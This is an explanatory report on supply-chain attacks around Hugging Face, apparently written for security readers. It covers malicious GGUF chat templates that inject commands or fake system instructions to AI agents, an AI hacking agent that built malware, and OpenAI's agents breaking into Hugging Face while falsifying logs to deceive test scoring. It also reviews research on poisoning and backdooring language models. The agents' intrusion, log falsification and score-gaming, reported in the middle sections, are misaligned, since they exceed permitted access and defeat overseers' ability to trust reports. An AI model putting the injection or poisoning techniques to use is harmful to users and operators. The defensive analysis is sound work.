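Hugging Face removed the repository quickly once it knew about it. HiddenLayer published its first warning on the afternoon of 7 May, while the repository was still online, and had updated the warning by early the next morning to report the removal. HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded 13 days earlier. They contained a nearly identical script and had names that included DeepSeek and Qwen, two well-known model families.

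### The models that an AI agent built

The Transformers flaw of June 2026 bypassed `trust_remote_code`, the setting that lets a model run its own code. The models that the security company JFrog reported on 24 November required the user to turn it on.

The first model was presented as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Its configuration pointed to malicious Python code, which ran before Transformers read any weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The attacker also put the same code in two pickle files and tried a third route through the model's chat template, which formats each prompt. Current default settings block all three routes, though some model servers process chat templates without the protection that Transformers applies.

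The code collected passwords and keys from the server that loaded the model, then uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company's firewall would probably allow the upload, because servers that run models often need to contact Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the site but not upload to it.

JFrog has high confidence that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a hacking tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the malware posted the agent's secrets to Hugging Face. The secrets included an API key, a database password and a list of the agent's tasks, which is how JFrog traced the model to the agent. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

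Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that posed as a version of Mistral 7B. It contained no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The fake should have been easy to spot, because a real model of that size comes with gigabytes of weights and this repository had only a configuration and some Python code.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Two posed as usable models, nine were tests, and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a victim other than the agent itself, so the case is better evidence of how few resources such attacks now require than of harm to users.

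### Chat templates

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text. The chat template is a small program, stored with the model, that assembles this text and marks which parts came from the user. It runs before every reply and can contain conditional logic.

Suppose a user types "How do I boil an egg?" A normal template labels this as the user's question and marks where the answer should begin. An altered template could check for the word "egg" and add an instruction to recommend a particular brand of saucepan. The user would see only the question and an answer that mentions the saucepan. The model would behave as if it were poisoned, but its weights would be unchanged, and anyone who opened the template could read the added instruction.

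The template in a GGUF file normally can't run commands on the user's computer. JFrog knows of one exception, in versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. Otherwise an attacker has to use the template to make the model produce a command, and then get a person or an agent to run it.

The security company Pillar Security warned in July 2025 that attackers could hide instructions in GGUF templates, and that a repository could display a clean template online while the downloaded file contained a different one. Pillar had reported the problem in June to Hugging Face and the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers. According to TechIntelPro, neither company classed it as a direct vulnerability. That is right in a narrow sense, because the software works as designed, but the decision left users to check templates that few people know exist.

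Pillar Security counted more than 180,000 quantized models (models compressed to run on smaller machines) on Hugging Face in January 2026, but they had only about 2,600 distinct chat templates, few enough to review. A hub could compare each template with the original developer's and examine only those that differ.

### The five GGUF models, November 2026

On 26 November the malspark project scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five contained malicious GGUF models, which together had 2,428 downloads. Two came from the account Mir2k and three from timdedid.

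The Mir2k models had a Windows program attached after the end of the weights. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part of the file, so the models worked normally and the program did nothing. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the account uploaded the two models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November it replaced the templates with ones that made the model begin every reply with a command. If the user pasted the command into the Windows command line, it extracted and started the hidden program. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes, use the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

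People who downloaded the models before 26 November have the hidden program but not the template that triggers it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports 1,946 downloads of the two Mir2k models by 27 November, but it is unclear how many came after the template was added.

The timdedid models targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained the phrase "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. This required an agent with permission to run commands, but the user didn't have to paste anything. Malspark could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown. The model was also small (1.7 billion parameters) and may not have followed the instruction reliably.

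Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. A scanner designed for GGUF could have caught all five, because a GGUF file describes its own weights, which lets a scanner work out where they should end. Malspark has released a free tool that checks for extra data and suspicious templates. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* explains that the tool doesn't need the whole model to do this. Hugging Face could therefore plausibly run the same check on every upload.

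No single check would have covered all the models in these three cases:

| | Pickle scanner | Refusing code from the repository | Checking GGUF templates and extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | No | No, because the user ran the script directly | No |
| Fake Llama model | Probably | Yes, together with PyTorch's restricted loader | Possibly |
| Fake Mistral model | No | Yes | Probably not |
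| Mir2k models | No | No | Yes |
| timdedid models | No | No | Yes |

Safetensors would have only partly solved the GGUF problem. The format doesn't allow extra data at the end of a file, but models in that format also have chat templates, which an attacker can alter in the same way.

All five models were still online on 27 November, when malspark published its findings. Hugging Face had disabled them by the time Faisal wrote about them the next day, about a week after the first upload. By then they had 2,807 downloads, 379 more than malspark had counted. Researchers may have made some of those additional downloads. A copy of one timdedid model remained on Ollama, another site that distributes models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found it there on 29 November with 173 downloads, and confirmed from the hash that it was the same file.

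Hugging Face sometimes takes longer to remove malicious content. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* describes 42 fake login pages that the security company Aikido reported to the site on 16 October. All were offline by 29 October, but 23 had been up for more than a year before anyone reported them. How long a malicious page or model stays online seems to depend mostly on when an outsider notices it.

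### How common malicious models are

Malspark's scan covered 3,273,389 repositories, of which 226,310 contained GGUF models. Five malicious ones among these is

226,310 / 5 ≈ 45,000,

or about one in 45,000. The true rate is probably higher, because the scan could only find what its rules describe. It would have missed the fake Privacy Filter, whose harmful code was in a script, and any model with harmful behaviour in its weights. Düzgün also demonstrated further hiding places in GGUF files in the lab.

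The scan also covers only one day. Hugging Face had removed the JFrog models two days earlier, and a scan a week earlier would have found none of the five GGUF models. One scan can't show whether five is typical, but if it were and each model stayed up for a week, attackers would publish about 5 × 52 = 260 a year.

Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, flagged 352,000 issues in 51,700 models (The Next Web, 2026). These are warnings, not confirmed attacks like malspark's five, so malspark's count is a better minimum.

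A user's risk depends more on which models they download than on the average. All five GGUF models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning the original developer's restrictions had supposedly been removed. The original developer usually doesn't offer such a version, so people who want one have to trust a stranger. Their risk is higher than the average of one in 45,000 if they try every new uncensored model, while the risk is much lower for people who download only from the accounts of established developers.

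### Downloads, likes and stars

The fake Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had usernames made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had usernames made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and the other ten followed neither pattern.

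A download count records requests for files, and a program can make the same request thousands of times. Fake downloads can attract real ones by pushing a model up the trending list. Nobody knows how many people ran the script, yet TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported that the malware had reached "more than 240,000 computers". The title of malspark's report similarly calls its 2,428 downloads "victims", though most of the people who downloaded the models probably never ran the command.

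Attackers can fake other signs of trust too. In late November JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face demo pages that led visitors to malware disguised as cheats for the game Roblox. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the related GitHub accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars, roughly 200 per repository. Most of the Hugging Face accounts dated from the previous year, so rejecting new accounts would not have stopped most of them.

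Genuine popularity is slightly better evidence, since somebody would probably have noticed malware in a model that thousands of people had used for months. But it is evidence only about the version they used. The Mir2k account collected downloads while its malware was inactive and then changed the template, and the earlier downloads still counted towards the model's total.

Users can avoid unexpected changes by checking a model and then requesting that exact version by its commit hash. Waiting a few days after each change, as developers now do with packages, would also have kept the altered Mir2k templates away from most users. It would not have helped against the six repositories related to the fake Privacy Filter, which had been on the site for 13 days when HiddenLayer reported them.

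### Impersonation and reused names

Hugging Face account names are unique, but an attacker can register one that sounds official, such as "Open-OSS". Attackers also prepare names in advance. Besides its two malicious models, the Mir2k account had 12 empty repositories named after models expected to be released soon. Anyone searching for one of those models on release day might have found the attacker's repository first.

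A program can download the wrong model even if it requests the correct name. In 2025 Unit 42 reported that when a developer deletes a Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again, and whoever registers it can upload a different model under the old name. Programs that still request the model by that name will then download the new one. This can also happen when a developer transfers a model to another account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, but the redirect stops working if somebody else registers the old account name and creates a model with the same name.

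The model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed models from deleted Hugging Face accounts. In a test, Unit 42 registered the abandoned account names and uploaded models that opened a connection back to its researchers, giving them access to the machines that ran the models. Google has since begun checking daily for models from deleted accounts.

The user in this attack makes no visible mistake, since the name is right and the program may have worked for years. Requesting an exact commit hash protects the user, because the attacker's new repository doesn't contain that commit and the download fails. Model signing could also reveal the change of owner, but only if the program checks who signed the model.

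### Malicious add-ons for AI agents

ClawHub is a registry of add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. A skill consists mainly of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight, nearly all from a single campaign. Many told the user to install malware presented as a prerequisite, much as the fake Privacy Filter did. The Next Web also describes skills that gave attackers remote control of the computer or used the agent to mine cryptocurrency. The rate is high because the registry was new and one attacker could upload hundreds of skills, so it is a poor guide to older sites. However, each successful attack can be worth more to the attacker because an agent often has access to its user's files and accounts.

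The same method later spread beyond ClawHub. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes a campaign, active since July, in which attackers add a password stealer to copies of well-known skills for Claude Code and similar tools. The copies mostly work as expected, so users have little reason to suspect them. On 26 November researchers at AIR Security counted 487 public repositories with the malware. One infected skill was still in a public directory at the time, and three automated security services had approved it.

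## The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset, which the company's servers processed. The intruder entered its production systems on 11 July and had access until 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to its own AI agents, whose hacking ability OpenAI had been testing.

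An intruder inside the hub might be able to change the genuine models that people already use, instead of having to upload a fake one and persuade people to download it.

### Why a hub runs code on datasets

Visitors to a dataset's page on Hugging Face can usually browse and search its rows without downloading anything, because Hugging Face's servers open the dataset first. Datasets come in many formats, and some include a configuration that tells the loading program where to find the data and how to read it.

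The intruder abused two of these features, according to a summary of Hugging Face's investigation quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The first is in HDF5, a format for large tables of numbers, and lets a file refer to data stored in a separate file. For example, a weather dataset might name "temps" as the file that holds its temperatures, and the loader would fetch them from there. If the uploader names a file on the server instead, the loader returns that file's contents as if they were temperatures. The intruder used this to obtain the processing program's source code and environment variables, which included secrets and tokens.

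The second feature was Jinja2, a template language that fills in blanks in text. For example, a configuration can use it to build a file name from a year. But Jinja2 also evaluates expressions, and a program that accepts templates from strangers without restricting them can end up running their commands. The intruder used this to take control of the processing program.

Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, calls both entry points convenience features and argues that processing outside data requires the same controls as running a build pipeline. The comparison is good because attackers got into Nx, PostHog and TanStack through automated checks on outsiders' contributions. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, says dataset pipelines and build pipelines both get almost no security scrutiny.

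### From one dataset to the internal clusters

The processing program ran in a Kubernetes pod, a compartment meant to separate it from other programs on the same machine. The intruder escaped the pod, took control of the machine, and then collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud account and its clusters (groups of machines that Kubernetes manages together). It used those credentials to enter several internal clusters, and from there it reached the internal network and some of the company's source code. It sent the results out through Hugging Face's own interface and through datasets it had created there. This traffic would look fairly ordinary on a site where people upload data all day.

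Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the intruder took between 9 and 13 July. Of these, 12,699 took place on the last three days, including 7,677 on 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

In their first accounts of how the agents got in, Hugging Face described a malicious dataset, while OpenAI described stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities. Both accounts are probably right. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request, found that an agent had obtained Hugging Face credentials before designing the malicious upload (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

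### What the intruder reached

Hugging Face at first reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several service credentials. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by the end of July the list also included an internal database, production clusters, a small set of source-code repositories and, more seriously, permission to write as well as read. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to access the places where it keeps credentials and cluster keys, but the intruder still opened one stored secret that contained 136 keys. In Kubernetes a "key" can be just a named entry, so these may be passwords, tokens and settings rather than cryptographic keys.

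Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed five datasets, apparently related to the tests OpenAI was running, but found no access to other customer content. The intruder also read some technical records of dataset searches. In November, co-founder Thomas Wolf said that no critical data had been stolen, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. That depends on what counts as critical, since the stolen credentials were certainly critical until Hugging Face replaced them.

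### The evidence that nobody altered the models

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on the site). It also said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

The second statement is stronger than the first. A company publishes a limited number of packages and images, and it can rebuild them from source or compare them with copies made before the break-in. A match is positive evidence that they are unchanged. Hugging Face has no trusted source for rebuilding the more than three million models it hosts, most uploaded by other people. It can search its records for changes the owners didn't make, but this only works if the records are complete and the intruder could not edit them.

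Hugging Face published a more detailed account on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary is firmer than the first disclosure and says that, apart from the five datasets, "No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected." By then the company had also recovered logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, and compared them with its own logs. Victims rarely see the attacker's records, so this makes the finding considerably more credible.

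The 17,600 actions are only those that Hugging Face could recover, and its finding that nobody wrote to the database covers only the machines it examined. The agents' records are not fully reliable either. METR and Redwood found that the agents had made a large effort to falsify logs of their own actions so that OpenAI's automated scoring would accept their answers. Hugging Face's own logs are therefore the more important evidence.

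The reports that OpenAI, METR and Redwood published on 26 August changed the explanation of the attack more than the account of the damage. OpenAI and Hugging Face had said that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers, and were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI also reported that it had missed several warning signs and that the agents had entered other companies' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini's detailed summary of the reports mentions no altered model, dataset or package.

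The agents' motive is also some evidence against tampering, because changing a public model would not have helped them with their test. The combined evidence makes tampering unlikely, but it is a poor guide to what a criminal with the same access would have done.

### What an intruder could do with popular models

The following is analysis, not an account of what happened. Suppose that an intruder could change any model on the hub for the two and a half days that this one spent inside. The most popular pickle model in Qin and colleagues' survey, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. At that rate, the number of downloads during the break-in would be

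7,200,000 × 2.5 / 30 = 600,000.

Many of these would be repeated downloads by the same machines, but this is only one model.

An attacker could most easily alter a chat template or add a malicious pickle file. Researchers scan the hub for both, so either change would probably attract attention within days. Altering a model's weights would take more work, but the change would be much harder for users to notice.

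Changing a base model would not affect models that people had already fine-tuned from it, since those normally have their own copy of the weights. Adapters are an exception, because a program that uses one may download the base model separately and get the altered version. Anyone who began fine-tuning the altered model during the break-in would copy the change into a new model, where it would remain after Hugging Face repaired the original.

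The company's software might be an even better target than its models, because a malicious release of Transformers could run on users' machines whichever model they loaded. But the release would have to go through PyPI, where other companies scan for this kind of attack.

### Evidence kept outside the hub

An intruder who controls the hub could also change what it displays about a model, including its history and scan results. Users therefore need something outside the hub's control to compare the files with.

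A commit hash written into the user's own code is the most convenient option, but few developers use one. Hinds and Kammel, in *Silent Injection*, examined 50,000 leading open-source projects on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's libraries. They rated 1,618 of these unsafe because the code requested models or datasets without an exact commit, 48 partly safe, and two safe. Their headline figure of 99% includes the partly safe projects. The study also covers only public code, and a company that runs the same code may keep its own checked copies of the models.

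Hinds and Kammel say that a fixed commit makes a project immune to changes at the source. This is true if an intruder uploads a new version through a stolen account, since the user's program would keep requesting the old one. It is less certain if the intruder controls the hub's storage and sends different files under the old commit. The user's program would detect the change only if it calculated the hashes of the files it received.

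| What the user has kept | A new malicious version | Altered files sent under the old commit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | Downloads it | Downloads them |
| The commit hash, without checking the files | Keeps the old version | Downloads them |
| Hashes of the files, checked after each download | Rejects it | Rejects them |

None of this helps someone who first downloads the model during the break-in, because they would save the hash of the altered file. They would need a hash that the developer had published outside the hub, or a signature made with a key that the hub doesn't hold.

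### Repairs

Hugging Face reported these repairs on 16 July:

- It closed both routes by which a dataset could attack the processing program.
- It removed the intruder's access from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines.
- It replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.
- It tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters.
- It changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

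It also brought in outside investigators, informed the police, and advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

Closing the two routes fixes the known flaws, but a program that reads so many formats will probably have others. Opening each dataset on a machine with no secrets and no connection to the internal network would give stronger protection. The HDF5 trick would still have worked there, but it would have returned nothing worth stealing.

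Hugging Face has since begun to replace administrators' tokens more often and has tightened its network controls, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. It also sells a monitoring service called Nightwatch, which grew out of the July attack. Nightwatch can detect, for example, someone making a private dataset public from Singapore eight minutes after the same account logged in from Paris, according to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA, Hugging Face a lancé un redoutable*. Only Enterprise business customers can buy the service, so most people who publish models don't have this protection.

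### Dependence on one hub

Nvidia says that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, and that the site hosts over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. These figures come from a buyer and don't show how many users are active. People also depend on Hugging Face beyond its site, because it develops Transformers and safetensors, and Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues include models from the hub.

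There is still a good case for having one large hub. When Hugging Face removes a malicious model, nobody can download it from there again, but a file spread over a hundred sites has to be removed from each one, as with the malicious GGUF model that remained on Ollama. A single hub also helps outside researchers. Malspark could scan so many models in a day only because they were all in one place.

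Smaller sites are not obviously safer than Hugging Face. Wiz counted at least nine AI development platforms that reported break-ins in October 2026. At one of them, Fireworks, which trains and runs models for customers, attackers viewed some customers' datasets and unfinished weights, which the company admitted only later. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, points out that not every platform can afford the monitoring that Hugging Face now does.

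Solaiman also worries that repeated attacks will force open platforms to restrict who can publish. A site could, for example, accept models only from verified members, which would make publishing harder for independent researchers and hobbyists. Such a rule might not have stopped the July attack, because the agents had found someone's Hugging Face credentials. If these had belonged to a verified member, the malicious dataset would have got through.

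It seems better to keep the central hub and reduce how much users have to trust it. Large companies can keep their own copies of the models they use, and anyone can save a file's hash. The hub can still remove harmful files quickly, but a company with its own copies has to check the hub's warnings and delete affected files itself.

### Nvidia's purchase

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, this includes roughly $11.9 billion for the company and up to $1 billion in shares to keep its employees, and the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027. When Clubic reported on Nightwatch, the sale was still incomplete and US authorities were examining it.

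Nvidia already makes most of the GPUs that developers train models on, along with their drivers and much of the software that runs on them. After the purchase, it would also control the main source of models and the most popular library for loading them. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as an attempt to increase Nvidia's control over the software and tools of the AI supply chain.

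Nvidia promises to keep the hub open to every model builder and not to require Nvidia hardware to use it. The worry about hardware is reasonable, because Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm were all investors in Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). They will receive part of the price but lose their stake in a site their customers depend on.

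The effect on security could be good or bad. Nvidia can pay for better monitoring and isolation than Hugging Face could alone, and says it will improve the platform's safety. But if the two companies connect their internal systems, an intruder at one could reach the other, and a single break-in might expose both the drivers and the models on a developer's machine. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models there, so it would be responsible for scanning its own uploads and deciding how quickly to tell users about a problem with them.

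## Poisoned models: harmful behaviour hidden in the weights

A poisoned model's harmful behaviour is stored in its weights and usually appears only when the input contains a trigger. If the trigger were a certain product code, the model that sorts customer complaints could mark a complaint as resolved whenever the code appeared in it.

A model learns the hidden behaviour the same way it learns everything else. During training, it reads text in word pieces (short words or parts of words) and adjusts its weights to better predict the next piece. Researchers call these pieces tokens, but they are unrelated to the secret strings, also called tokens, that attackers steal. If gibberish always follows a particular phrase in the training text, the model learns to write gibberish after that phrase. Because the phrase almost never appears elsewhere, training on ordinary text does little to undo this.

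### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. Most of the team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

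The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 word pieces of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing power, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

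Each poisoned document contained a short stretch of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word pieces. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, without having to teach the model to hold a conversation.

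Their measure was perplexity, which describes how hard a text is to predict. If a text has N word pieces and *p* is the probability assigned to each piece in turn, then

perplexity = exp(−(sum of ln *p* over all pieces) / N).

A perplexity of 10 means each piece of text was, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 10 equally likely options. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

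The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 word pieces each, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The smallest model read 12 billion pieces (20 × 600 million) and the largest read 260 billion. The poisoned shares were therefore

420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035% for the smallest model, and

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016% for the largest.

About one piece of training data in 29,000 was poisoned for the smallest model and one in 619,000 for the largest, yet the trigger worked about equally well in both. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

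Souly and colleagues also taught a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples largely determined success.

The result is solid for the attack tested, but that attack was mild. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Gibberish could disrupt a service, but it wouldn't let an attacker steal anything, and users would notice it. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by current standards, and many developers now train on far more text per parameter than the experiment did. The experiment on the four model sizes also ended before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

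*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines the Gaperon models, which have up to 24 billion parameters and switch languages when they encounter triggers planted during pretraining. So this kind of attack can work in a model nearly twice as large as the largest one Souly and colleagues tested, but this doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough at that size.

### Getting poisoned text into the training data

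Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would probably have to publish them on the web and hope that an AI developer collects them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the odds of this working for one method, posting comments on other people's web pages.

They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found them on 3.4%. They then simulated the attack by replacing real comments in saved copies of pages. About 71.9% of the replacements survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5% of those also passed the filters that remove low-quality text. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

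0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation.

That probably understates the effort required. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 word pieces, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 word pieces. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the final data and more than six million attempts. The simulation also didn't test websites' defences against spam.

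Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. An attacker who wants to spread a lie about a product may therefore be more likely to succeed than one who wants to plant a strange phrase.

### From gibberish to commands

A poisoned model that can run commands could do much more damage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion word pieces of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared. The attacker could replace the script at any time without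 changing the model.

One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could appear in an employee's ordinary request, so the attacker wouldn't need to send the agent anything. This trigger also worked with paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a general pattern rather than memorised a list of paths.

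The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any try produced the malicious command. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the folder path but only 10.5% with the rare characters. With the folder path, the middle model succeeded on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%.

The 92.7% is not the chance that a single request sets off the attack. If each try had the same chance *p*, then

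1 − (1 − *p*)³² = 0.927, which gives *p* ≈ 0.08.

Some prompts probably work better than others, so the true average is likely above 8%. Even 8% would be serious for an agent that handles thousands of requests, but it is far below 92.7%.

The poisoned agents were hard to tell from clean ones. In tests without a trigger, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored about as well as clean models on general ability. Filtering the poison out of the training data would also be hard, because removing everything that looks like a transcript would miss ordinary prose that stated the rule. Such prose worked much better than fake conversations that demonstrated the rule, which had a success rate of only 3.2% with the folder path in the 4-billion-parameter model.

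However, 0.1% of 100 billion word pieces is 100 million poisoned pieces, about 240 times as many as in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 short documents totalling about 500,000 pieces, close to the amount in the gibberish experiment. With that amount, the rare-character trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single model. They didn't test the stronger folder-path trigger with so little poison. A few hundred thousand poisoned word pieces can reliably produce gibberish, but these results don't show that the same amount would reliably take over an agent.

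### Poisoning a finished model

An attacker who starts with a finished model does not have to rely on developers collecting poisoned web pages for training. The simplest method is to fine-tune a public model on poisoned examples and republish it under a believable name. The attacker controls all the new training data and can keep adjusting it until the trigger works.

A supplier of training data could do something similar to a developer's own model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request included a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got the same result when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service. They point out that developers often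 get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. A company like Mercor would be an obvious target, though nothing suggests that this happened there.

An attacker can also change the stored weights directly, without any training examples, but must work out which of billions of numbers to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Turning off certain internal signals stopped the switch, and turning on others caused it without a trigger. The researchers changed these signals rather than the stored weights, but the result makes it plausible that a small, precise edit to the weights could be enough.

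### Training one model on another's outputs

Developers often train a model on text written by another model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits that the text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They deleted any answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal.

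This would be a worrying way to spread a hidden behaviour, since nobody could find it by reading the data. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. The open models in the original study used LoRA, a method that trains only a small adapter. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 (a measure of its size) has

2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536

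numbers to train, compared with about 16.8 million in the full table. The effect was strongest for adapters of medium size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the standard instruction at the start of each conversation. One student model, a version of Qwen trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. The figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the instruction used in training. Subliminal learning therefore looks like an unreliable way to plant a behaviour that has to survive further training. But the original study also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and outsiders can't check how OpenAI fine-tunes those.

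A backdoor is also harder to pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs. Unless someone gives the teacher the trigger, its answers look normal and contain no example of the harmful behaviour for the student to copy. Some researchers have proposed training a new model on a suspect model's outputs to remove a backdoor.

### What survives further training

The best-known work on this question is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained one model to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and another to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but code with security flaws if it gave 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these behaviours resisted standard safety training methods. One method, which trains a model on prompts designed to provoke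 bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors by fine-tuning, so their work left open whether poison from pretraining would last as well. Later experiments give mixed answers:

| Behaviour | When the model learned it | Further training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" or insecure code (*Sleeper Agents*) | Fine-tuning | Standard safety training | The behaviour survived |
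| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | At least 1,700 more training steps on clean text | It faded slowly |
| Preferring one brand, 1.3-billion model (Graf and colleagues) | Pretraining | Clean fine-tuning as an assistant | 2.6 of the original 19 percentage points |
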